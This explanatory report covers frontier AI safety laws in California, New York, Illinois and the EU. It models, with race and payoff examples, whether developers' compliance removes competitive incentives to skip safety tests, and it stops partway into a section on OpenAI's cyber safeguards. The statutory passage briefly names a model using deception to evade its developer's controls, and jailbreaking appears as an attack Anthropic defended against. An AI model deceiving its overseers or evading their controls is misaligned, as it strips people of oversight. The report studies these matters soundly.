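# Whether formal compliance with AI safety rules removes the incentives behind violations

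## What must an AI developer do to comply with a safety rule?

AI safety rules are the promises and laws that govern how companies test, release and secure their most capable general-purpose models. Most date from 2023 or later and apply to a small number of firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. These firms compete closely. If one spends three more weeks testing a model, its rivals have three more weeks to sell theirs before it launches, so a rule that delays a release also gives the firm a reason to break it. The reason can stay just as strong when a developer obeys the rule in full, or starts obeying it again after a fine. Whether compliance weakens that reason matters to a regulator deciding what to require of a firm it has already caught once.

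The laws of California, New York and Illinois define a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting both the original training run and later fine-tuning. The heavier duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those that had more than $500 million in revenue, together with their affiliates, in the previous calendar year.

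### Voluntary commitments

Companies wrote the first of these rules for themselves. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below the limits it had set.

A safety framework is a document in which a developer publishes which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards follow from the results. The best known are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The core is usually a set of if-then rules. The developer picks a capability, such as giving someone with basic training real help in making a biological weapon. It decides what level of that capability would be too dangerous to release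 without protection, and how it will test for it. Then it states what it will do if a model reaches that level: guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) more tightly, block certain requests, or hold back the release. The developer chooses all of these elements and can change them later.

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments gave no authority the power to fine them. A company that broke its own framework risked criticism and perhaps the loss of some staff or customers.

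### The laws

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Its central duty requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). SB 53 does not include the prohibition in SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, which would have banned the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025).

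A "catastrophic" risk here is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk counts only if the model would do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using its models inside the company.

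The developer must also publish a report with each new model that summarizes its risk assessments and their results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how far it follows its framework, though the Act excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith. It must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

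The duty to report critical safety incidents covers fewer events than its name suggests. Loss of control over a model or theft of its weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about also counts, and that can be property damage above $1 billion with nobody hurt. The only event that counts before any harm has occurred is a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A developer that merely skips one of its own tests has nothing to report under this duty. The attorney general would have to learn of the skipped test some other way, most plausibly from an employee. The Act protects staff responsible for managing these risks when they disclose a violation.

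Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The March 2026 amendments bring it into line with California's law, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that they also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, so a first violation will cost a developer at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one at most $3 million instead of $30 million. The amended Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

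The bill text published by the New York State Senate still differs from California's law in some ways. A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the same ten topics, while a California framework need only describe how the developer "approaches" them. The deadline for incident reports is 72 hours. New York also sets up a dedicated office in its Department of Financial Services, paid for by large developers. These developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file with the office. The department can also write rules, which could eventually define what "in detail" requires.

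Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which uses the same template and adds a mandatory audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In California, the Assembly committee proposed yearly outside audits from 2030, but the enacted law has none. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer has "substantially complied", where it deviated and why, and how good its internal controls are. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

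The European Union's AI Act covers providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay and keep the model secure. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out these duties in more detail, including a safety framework and a report on each model for the European Commission's AI Office. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must still meet all the Act's requirements and show the Commission another adequate way of doing so.

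| Rule | Whom the main duties cover | What they must do | Who checks | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (since January 2026) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; attorney general sues | $1 million per violation |
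| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours; file a disclosure statement every two years | Office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general sues | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Illinois SB 315 (disclosure statement from 2027, framework and audit from 2028) | As in California | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours; file a yearly disclosure statement; undergo a yearly independent audit | Independent auditor; state emergency management agency; attorney general sues | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
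| EU AI Act (duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026) | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Evaluate the model; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; secure the model | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In all three states, smaller frontier developers, those below the revenue line, must also publish a basic report with each model and report critical incidents. But the penalty clauses for these failures cover only large frontier developers, so the three Acts set no matching fine for smaller ones.

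More such laws may follow. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, sees an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the three enacted laws. In Congress, the draft Great American AI Act would impose similar transparency and incident-reporting duties and let a federal center set up a system of independent audits, according to the legal research group LawAI. Its frontier provisions closely follow the state laws, though Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* cautions that the bill may not advance in its current form. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

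### A rule that the developer writes

SB 53 and its two successors largely bind a developer to what it has written itself. The Assembly committee said in July 2025 that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for developers' plans, and legislators kept this feature even though they later changed much of the bill. The enacted Act lists topics a developer must address but lets it decide what to say about them. For example, a developer must define thresholds, but no provision fixes how low they should be. It must also describe how it uses outside assessors, but a framework that gave them a very small role would still address the topic.

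The same act can therefore be a violation at one company and lawful at another, and a developer that promises more testing takes on more legal risk. Suppose two developers both release a model without testing whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. One has a framework that promises this test before every release, so it has broken the law. The other promised the test only "where a significant increase in capability is expected" and judged in good faith that there was none, so it has probably complied. A developer may also amend its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

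Illinois's audit does not change this much. The auditor examines whether the company complies with the statute, which includes following its framework, and assesses its internal controls. The statute does not require the auditor to judge whether the framework's thresholds are sensible. The European rule is stricter on this point because the EU AI Act itself requires providers to mitigate systemic risk, and the Commission can tell a provider that its framework falls short.

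There are serious arguments for California's design. The companies hold most of the expertise, the technology changes faster than statutes do, and a standard fixed in 2025 could be useless or harmful by 2027. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, describes a bargain in which the state trusts developers to design their own risk management, has them disclose the evidence behind it, and empowers public bodies to check their claims. The report presents SB 53 as a first step meant to generate evidence for later policy. Checking is still the weaker part of the bargain. SB 53 gives no official the routine job of comparing a developer's tests with its framework, and the report concludes that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

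### One skipped test, three questions

When people say that a company "complied", they often conflate different things, which an invented case can help separate. A developer called Alder promises in its framework to test every new model, before release, for the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. After a rival announces a launch date, Alder skips the test and releases its model three weeks earlier than it otherwise could have. An employee tells the attorney general, and Alder pays a fine. Alder runs the test on its next model and publishes a summary of the result before releasing it.

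Alder met the requirement for the second model. This is formal compliance, which means doing what the text of a rule requires, whatever the effect. The framework, the test records and the published report are enough to establish it, which is a large part of its appeal. Alder knows in advance what it must do, and the state cannot punish it for failing to meet an unwritten standard.

*Did the test serve its purpose?* Substantive compliance means meeting a rule in a way that also serves the rule's purpose. This test is meant to find out whether the model is dangerous while there is still time to act. Alder complied substantively if its testers made a realistic attempt, with enough days and a version of the model that did not simply refuse their questions, and if a bad result could have delayed or changed the release. If the launch date could not move, the test produced little more than a document,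 though the records may look the same in both cases.

Whether a safety rule has failed also depends on whose purpose we judge it by. In its findings for SB 53, the California legislature declared an intent "to create more transparency" and added that collective safety "will depend in part on" developers taking due care. Showing that a compliant developer still takes large risks therefore does not show that the statute failed on its own terms. If Alder truthfully reports a weak test, readers learn that the test was weak, which improves transparency but not safety.

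*Does skipping the test still pay?* The incentive to violate is what a developer expects to gain by breaking a rule, less what it expects to lose by it. As a rough formula:

$$\text{incentive to violate} = G - (p \times F + L)$$

G is the expected gain from releasing early, p is the chance that the state detects and penalizes the breach, F is the fine, and L is whatever else Alder expects to lose, such as customers, staff, or damages if the model does harm. If G is greater than pF + L, Alder can expect to gain by skipping the test. Competitive pressure is the part of this incentive that comes from the market share, money or staff Alder would lose by being slower than its rivals.

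Running the test on the second model does not change any of these quantities, though the fine might have changed some. The attorney general may now watch Alder more closely, which raises p, and in New York or Illinois the cap on F triples after a first violation. Whether these changes outweigh a three-week head start depends on the sums involved. Alder's compliance on the second model is weak evidence that they do, because other explanations fit just as well. A conscientious new manager may have insisted on the test, or no rival may have been close to a launch that month. If Alder ran the test only because no rival was close, we should expect it to skip the test again when one is.

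A developer can comply with a safety rule and serve its purpose even if it would still benefit from skipping the required work. It can also comply without serving that purpose, by running a hurried test whose result nobody intends to use.

A developer can also violate a safety rule while acting more safely than its framework requires. Suppose the framework names a particular set of test questions, which is now outdated because every recent model answers them correctly. The safety team switches to a harder test, brings in outside experts and holds the model back for a month until the safeguards work, but nobody updates the framework. The developer has failed to comply with its own framework, which is a violation in all three states. The statutes soften this by tying the penalty to the severity of the violation, and the developer could have avoided the problem by amending the framework first.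 Still, a regulator who counts breaches would rank this developer below one that ran the outdated test and released its model on time.

Not every breach comes from an incentive. A company with nothing to gain from leaving out a test might still leave it out because an engineer misconfigured it or two teams each thought the other had run it. Raising the fine would do little to prevent these mistakes, but a better checklist might be enough.

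The incentive to violate a rule can also disappear because the rule is too weak. If a rule demands almost nothing, a developer gains almost nothing by breaking it (G is close to zero), and even a small fine makes compliance the better choice. A developer that promises only a test it can finish in an afternoon has no reason to skip it. This matters under laws that bind developers to their own frameworks, because the developer decides how much its framework demands. A company under pressure from a rival can make an easier promise instead of breaking a demanding one. The pressure then affects how the framework is drafted, which a record of violations and fines will not show.

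## Why does competition push developers to break safety rules, and when does a rule change that?

A developer that breaks or weakens its safety framework under pressure usually does so to reach customers before a rival. Economic models can show how large the advantage of being first must be before a developer gives up safety for it, and which kinds of rules change that decision. These models leave out a lot, so it also helps to look at what people inside the companies have said about the pressure.

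### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models AI development as a race in which a team can speed up by taking fewer precautions. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

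Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. Here e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0, a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own safety level alone. The simplest case is one in which nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. The teams then have no reason to choose differently, so they all pick the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than a rival's win. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are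 equal:

$$\frac{s\,e}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \quad \text{so} \quad s = \frac{\mu}{e\,n}$$

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

When µ (the importance of talent) and e (the enmity between teams) both equal 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, which means a 50% chance of disaster. With five teams, the level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. All of them would be better off if everyone took full precautions, but a team that does so alone will probably lose. Teams might reach this point gradually, as each reduces its precautions slightly in response to the others. If enmity falls to e = 0.5, two teams choose complete safety. A higher µ also improves safety, because talent then usually decides the race and a team gains little by taking fewer precautions.

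The risk of disaster also depends on what the teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. For two teams with µ = 2 and e = 1, the formula gives complete safety if nobody knows anyone's capability. If each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is about 33%, because a team that knows it is weak has reason to take risks. If all capabilities are public, the chance is about 42%, because the leader needs only to stay ahead of the runner-up and takes almost no precautions when the gap between them is small.

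There are exceptions. If enmity and µ are both low, the race can be safer when all teams' capabilities are public than when each team knows only its own. If each team knows only its own capability and µ is high enough, adding teams lowers the risk, because the winner is more likely to be a strong team that didn't need to skimp on safety.

The information in the model is about how capable each team is, and no team ever observes whether its rivals are taking precautions. A published risk assessment reveals something about both, and the model doesn't show how to weigh the effects of the two, so this result is not a case against transparency laws such as SB 53.

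The model has other limits. Armstrong and colleagues mention several refinements they left out, including uncertain estimates of capability and a race that unfolds over time. The model has no regulator, so it cannot be used to predict the effect of a fine. It also covers only one race, in which the winner takes the whole prize. Finally, every team counts a disaster as a total loss, whereas a company would bear only part of the harm from an accident, so the model probably understates the temptation to neglect safety.

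### Two developers and a market worth 100

Today's developers share a market and release one model after another, so a simpler example fits them better. Alder, the invented developer that skipped its biological weapons test, has one rival, Birch, and they share a market worth 100. If both do their safety work or both skip it, they move at equal speed and each gets 50. If only one skips it, that developer gets 80 and its rival gets 20. Expected accidents lower the payoff of any developer that skips by 10, whatever its rival does. The table gives Alder's payoff first and Birch's second.

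| | Birch is careful | Birch skips |
|---|---|---|
| Alder is careful | 50, 50 | 20, 70 |
| Alder skips | 70, 20 | 40, 40 |

If Birch is careful, Alder gets 70 by skipping and 50 by being careful. If Birch skips, Alder gets 40 by skipping and 20 by being careful. Alder gains 20 by skipping either way, and Birch faces the same choice. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both skip and get 40 each, although each would get 50 if both were careful.

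In the formula for the incentive to violate, G is the market share that a developer wins by skipping, or avoids losing if its rival skips. Here G is 30. L is 10 and counts only the harm that accidents do to the developer that skips, so the table would stay the same even if those accidents also did 200 of harm to the public.

A fine can outweigh this incentive. Suppose inspectors catch half of all violations and the fine is 50, so a developer that skips the safety work expects to lose 25. Skipping then earns 45 if the rival is careful and 15 if it is not, while being careful earns 50 and 20. Both developers therefore do the safety work, neither pays a fine, and each earns 50. But skipping would still earn 20 more if there were no fine. If the state cuts its inspections and catches only a quarter of violations, the expected fine falls to 12.5, and skipping becomes more profitable again. Even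 years of perfect compliance would not have revealed this risk, because the developers complied only while they thought inspectors were likely enough to catch them.

A change in the market can remove the incentive. Suppose a developer that skips safety work alone gets a share of only 55, leaving its careful rival with 45. Accidents then reduce the skipper's 55 to 45, less than the 50 it would have had by being careful. If the rival skips, the developer gets 45 by being careful and 40 by skipping too. Both developers therefore prefer to be careful, even without fines or inspections. Skipping becomes worthwhile only if doing it alone brings a share above 60, because the developer must win more than 10 from its rival to make up for the accidents.

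A rule can also *displace* the incentive to an activity it does not cover. Suppose the original market has an expected fine of 25 for skipping the test, but Alder could gain the same head start by cutting the staff who watch for misuse after release, which the rule does not mention. Cutting them would cost Alder 15 in expected accidents. If Birch runs the test and keeps its staff, Alder gets 65 by cutting its own staff and 50 by doing everything properly. If Birch cuts its staff, Alder gets 35 by doing the same and 20 by keeping them. Both developers therefore run the test and cut the staff. Their formal compliance is perfect, but their accidents cost more than before the law, and each earns 35, less than the 40 it earned without the law.

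A regulator that sees only that both developers ran their tests cannot tell which of these has happened. It would also need to know how much a head start is worth, and the evidence on that is thin. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that leads in AI do not last, citing a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. If leads fade this quickly, a developer may gain very little by skipping tests to save a few weeks, as in the case where the split is 55 to 45. But Abiri's figures compare countries rather than developers, and they measure performance rather than sales. A developer might use a three-week lead to sign customers who stay for years.

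The race model suggests the opposite. If capabilities are public, the leader takes the fewest precautions when its nearest rival is close behind. The two arguments differ because the prizes differ. In the race model even a tiny lead decides everything, while in a shared market a developer that falls slightly behind loses some customers and can win them back with its next release. The pressure should therefore grow as rivals draw level if one company will reach a decisive capability first, but it is more likely to ease if AI remains an ordinary software market.

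### How large would a fine have to be?

Rearranged, the formula for the incentive to violate shows that a fine deters only if the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the developer's net gain:

$$p \times F > G - L$$

If the state catches one violation in ten, the fine must be more than ten times what the developer gains from the violation to deter it. The chance of being caught may well be low in California, because there are no routine checks of developers' tests against their frameworks.

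Even if detection were certain, one fine at California's cap of $1 million would deter only violations worth less than that to the developer. A developer with revenue of $40 billion a year takes in about $110 million a day, so a violation that gained it 1% of a single day's revenue would be worth more than the largest fine.

A head start could easily be worth more than the maximum fine. If releasing a model three weeks early raised this developer's revenue by 1% during those weeks, it would bring in about $23 million more. Even if only a tenth of that were profit, the gain would be more than twice the maximum fine.

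Gallagher makes a similar point in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, comparing the $1 million cap with OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion in early 2026. But the fine has to exceed what the company gains from the particular violation, not some share of its total value, and for some duties that gain is very small. A developer saves almost nothing by publishing a revised framework late, so $1 million is probably enough to make it publish on time. The cap also weighs more on smaller firms. For a developer just above the law's $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is about seventeen hours' revenue.

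The European Union's maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover, so it grows with the company. For the developer with $40 billion in revenue, it would be $1.2 billion, or about eleven days' revenue. If regulators caught one violation in ten and charged the maximum, the expected fine per violation would be $120 million in Europe and $100,000 in California. But a regulator that usually fines far less than the maximum will deter far less than these figures suggest.

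The comparison leaves out repeated violations, court orders and reputation. One early release might involve several violations, such as a skipped test, a misleading statement about it and an incomplete report. Still, matching the $23 million in the example would take more than twenty of California's maximum fines.

Where the law allows a court to order a developer to stop selling a model, that order could matter much more than the fine, because the developer would lose the sales it broke the rule to win. This would reduce G. L also includes damage to the developer's reputation. A bank might drop a supplier that lied about its tests, and researchers might leave for a company they trust more. These losses are hard to estimate, but for the largest developers they probably exceed $1 million. If so, how well SB 53 deters violations depends less on the fine than on whether violations become public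 and whether customers and staff care.

### Standards that companies would choose for themselves

So far, the rule has worked only as a threat. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) makes the best formal case that a rule can do more than that, and also shows how a rule can do harm. The paper models a regulator and two companies that work on the same product in turn. The first company, the generalist, builds a general-purpose AI model, and the second, the specialist, adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening.

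The regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. The companies then bargain over how to share the revenue. Next, the generalist brings the product to some level of safety, and the specialist can raise it further. If either company walks away, neither earns anything. In the simplest version, revenue depends only on the product's final safety, and each company's cost is the square of the improvement it makes, so large improvements are disproportionately expensive.

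Suppose each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue and the companies split the revenue equally. With no rule, the generalist brings the product's safety to 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.5. Each earns 0.1875, which is half the revenue minus the cost of its own work.

Now the regulator requires the specialist, but not the generalist, to deliver a safety level of at least 0.4, which is below the product's current level of 0.5. The generalist can now do no safety work and rely on the specialist to reach 0.4 alone, so the product's safety falls to 0.4. The generalist's earnings rise slightly, to 0.2. The specialist does all the safety work and earns 0.04, which is still better than walking away.

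Laufer and colleagues call this backfiring. They prove that in the simple version there is always a weak standard for the specialist that backfires, however the companies share the revenue, as long as each gets some. Backfiring is another kind of displacement, in which the cost cutting moves to a company that the rule does not cover.

The result changes when the regulator sets suitable standards for both companies. Suppose the generalist must reach 0.5 and the specialist must reach 1. Each then improves the product by 0.5 and earns 0.25, a third more than with no rule. The product is also twice as safe as it would be with no rule.

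Both companies would gain a lot from this arrangement, but they can't secure it by agreement alone because the specialist would have an incentive to break its promise. Once the generalist has brought the product to 0.5, the specialist earns most by stopping at 0.75, which leaves the generalist with 0.125, less than it would have earned with no agreement. The generalist expects this and will not do the extra work. A rule that binds the specialist solves the problem. Laufer and colleagues therefore describe regulation as a commitment device, which makes a promise believable by removing the option of breaking it. They add that both companies would be willing to pay for such a rule, and that this may help explain why some companies call for regulation.

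Alder and Birch are in a similar position. An expected fine above 20, applied to both, raises each developer's earnings from 40 to 50, and neither ever has to pay it. Each would therefore support the law, even though each would like an exemption for itself. The law changes their incentives by giving them a reason to want it kept and enforced, but they are still tempted to skip a test.

The result has limits when applied to AI developers. The companies in the model are partners who share revenue, while Alder and Birch take customers from each other. Everyone in the model also obeys the standard, so it cannot show how much enforcement is necessary. And the backfiring result concerns rules that apply only to the companies adapting an AI model, whereas SB 53 and its successors regulate the developers of frontier models. The result is therefore more of a warning to legislators who plan to regulate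 only the uses of AI, and does not imply that these laws will make AI less safe.

### What developers say about the pressure

These models show how competition could undermine safety, but not how strong the pressure is in practice. The most detailed account from inside a company comes from Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise the idea of safety frameworks in 2023 and later led the rewrite of Anthropic's. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitment to pause if it could not make its models safe enough. Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) explains why he pushed for the change.

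Anthropic's old policy set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, including one for help with weapons of mass destruction and one for automating AI research. People at the company generally understood that crossing the higher thresholds would require security strong enough to stop state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or slowing it almost as much. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and to declare that safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls.

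Even when a company runs the test, the people who interpret the result face pressure to read it leniently. Stricter rules increase this pressure because a bad result would hurt the company more, so it gains more from a lenient reading. GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance, reports the same concern in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold.

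Karnofsky's account is good evidence that Anthropic was under pressure to understate its models' capabilities, since an employee gains little for his company by admitting this. But he led the work on the new policy, so he had reason to present the old one as unworkable. One critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* also complained that other readers were ignoring the financial interests of Anthropic's leaders. The account gives no evidence that the pressure changed a result, and Karnofsky denies that it led to unreasonable ones.

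Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* adds that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulators' help. Alder has the same complaint in the example, since it gets 20 if it is careful while Birch skips, when it could have had 40. Anthropic's complaint may well be sincere, but it is also convenient for a company that has just relaxed its own rule.

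Karnofsky rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma. He writes that some companies not far behind the leaders would treat another company's pause as an opportunity. That alone is consistent with a prisoner's dilemma, since in the example Birch gains by rushing when Alder is careful. But he seems to mean that some rivals would not want a joint slowdown either. If Birch were well behind, it might earn 20 if both developers were careful but 35 if both rushed. It would then have no reason to support a rule that binds them both. The argument for regulation as a commitment device works only for companies that would gain from mutual restraint.

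Incomplete enforcement could also put responsible developers at a disadvantage, as Karnofsky warned in an earlier article on safety commitments. If regulators can fine Alder but not Birch, because Birch operates abroad or hides its violations better, Alder does its safety work and gets 20, while Birch skips the work and gets 70. The law has then made Alder poorer and left Birch with most of the market.

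Investors also put pressure on developers. As Gallagher recounts, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued in July 2024 that companies would discard their safety frameworks once these became inconvenient. Training models takes billions of dollars, and in their view the investors and cloud companies that provide the money and computing power will not accept safety commitments that reduce their returns. Even a company whose founders care more about safety than profit must therefore behave much like any other, or lose its place at the frontier.

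OpenAI's experience in November 2023 gives this argument some support. When the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, Microsoft had no board seat but supplied much of the company's money and computing power. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and the staff who wanted to follow him, and he was back in his job within days. The episode shows how much power a major investor can have, but it is little evidence of whether investors would use that power against a safety measure, because the board had not given safety as its reason for dismissing him. Hermle and Leicht's prediction seems more plausible after Anthropic's change of policy, though Karnofsky maintains that the old commitments were badly designed and that the new policy will reduce risk more effectively.

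Many outside experts also take the pressure seriously. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI. The experts rated competitive dynamics, a race between developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems, among the five most severe. On average, they gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, within five years if companies and governments took no further measures. When they assumed that pragmatic safety measures were in place, they no longer put the chance above 10%. These estimates are opinions that nobody can check against past catastrophes of this kind, but they suggest that the experts thought policy could reduce the danger.

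Karnofsky also describes a case where a policy with no legal force seems to have changed what a company did. Anthropic wanted to stop users from tricking its models into helping with chemical and biological weapons, a practice known as jailbreaking. He believes the policy made its defenses much stronger. The work needed help from many departments with other priorities, and the policy made it a public goal with the leadership's support. Employees who got in the way could expect objections from colleagues, and missing the goal would have embarrassed the company.

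A rule can therefore change the incentives of the people inside a company even if its competitive position stays the same. Karnofsky concludes that the most effective goals are ambitious but achievable. This fits the deterrence condition, since embarrassment and a poor performance review may be enough to get a difficult engineering project finished but are unlikely to outweigh the losses from a years-long pause.

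### Customers who pay for safety

All of this assumes that safety work costs a developer business, but it can also win customers. An unreliable model is a poor product, and some of the research that makes models safer also makes them follow instructions better. In Laufer and colleagues' model of two companies, safer products earn more, so both companies do some safety work even without a rule. Abiri goes further, arguing that good regulation often speeds up innovation because clear rules reduce uncertainty. He adds that companies report that well-designed governance helps their development run smoothly. Much of the research he draws on concerns environmental regulation, and one review he cites concludes that such rules generally have small effects on competitiveness, which is a weaker claim than saying they help.

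Customers could remove Alder's incentive to skip its test if they knew about the skipping and enough of them left over it. Skipping leaves Alder 20 better off, so the customers who left would have to be worth more than 20 to it. A buyer can see a model's speed and price, but usually has to take the developer's word for how carefully it ran its tests. Published reports and outside audits might help, since they give a careful developer evidence to show its customers.

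A bank that buys an AI model wants it to keep client data private and calculate correctly, and it may pay more for a developer that can prove this. The bank gains almost nothing from a test of whether the model could help a stranger make a biological weapon. Safeguards against such misuse can even lose a developer business. Karnofsky mentions that customers complained to Anthropic when its filters for dangerous requests blocked harmless ones, and that some asked for exemptions. The market can reward a developer for protecting its own customers, but SB 53 and similar laws are mainly about catastrophes whose victims would mostly be other people.

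## How can a developer meet a rule without serving its purpose?

A company that dislikes a rule can often satisfy its wording while avoiding most of the burden. Researchers described several ways of doing this in other fields before AI developers had any safety rules to follow.

The American sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how employers responded to the civil rights laws of the 1960s, which banned discrimination but gave little guidance on how to comply. Many employers set up equal opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. In a 1992 article and later work, Edelman argued that an employer could have all of these without changing whom it hired or promoted, and that judges still came to accept them as evidence that it had obeyed the law. This is symbolic compliance, which means adopting policies, offices and documents that look like compliance but do not affect decisions.

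Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan described a more deliberate technique in their work on British company accounts in the 1990s. A parent company had to report its subsidiaries' debts, so lawyers designed companies that the parent controlled in practice but that fell just outside the legal definition of a subsidiary. McBarnet and Whelan called this creative compliance, which means following the letter of a rule while defeating its aim. A more precise legal definition may not help much, since lawyers can also use it to see exactly what to avoid.

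A company can also carry out its policy faithfully and still miss the goal. Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell described this problem in a 2012 review and distinguished it from the more familiar one of policies that nobody carries out. For example, a developer can run every test it promised, in good faith, and still miss a danger if the tests cannot detect it.

Something like this may be happening in AI companies. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who do responsible AI work. It finds that the work has become more routine and that companies use more toolkits and guidelines, but that staff often lack training and support, and the tools often don't fit the products they work on. Most of the studies relied on interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so they are better evidence of how staff experience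 the work than of whether it makes products safer.

### Where the charges come from

Since August 2025, critics have accused OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI of evading their own safety frameworks. Most of the accusations come from one group, the Midas Project, which describes itself as an AI safety organization that uses public advocacy to push companies toward stronger self-governance. Gallagher's article on safety commitments is the group's own account of these accusations.

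*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group ARI, predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, so it isn't surprising that another advocacy group, Midas, is doing this work. But these charges cannot show how common the conduct is. Midas chooses which cases to publicize, and the charges concern four of the twelve developers with published policies listed in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the research organization METR.

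Critics also tend to use "violation" for three different things: breaking a rule, reading it in a way that others dispute, and changing it as the law allows. No regulator or court is known to have ruled on any of these charges by mid-November 2026, so the best available check is to compare them with what the developers wrote.

### OpenAI and the "High" cyber safeguards

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on February 5, 2026. In the accompanying safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated a model as "High" in cybersecurity for the first time. It had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all of OpenAI's three cyber tests. The chief executive, Sam Altman, was less guarded, calling it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026).

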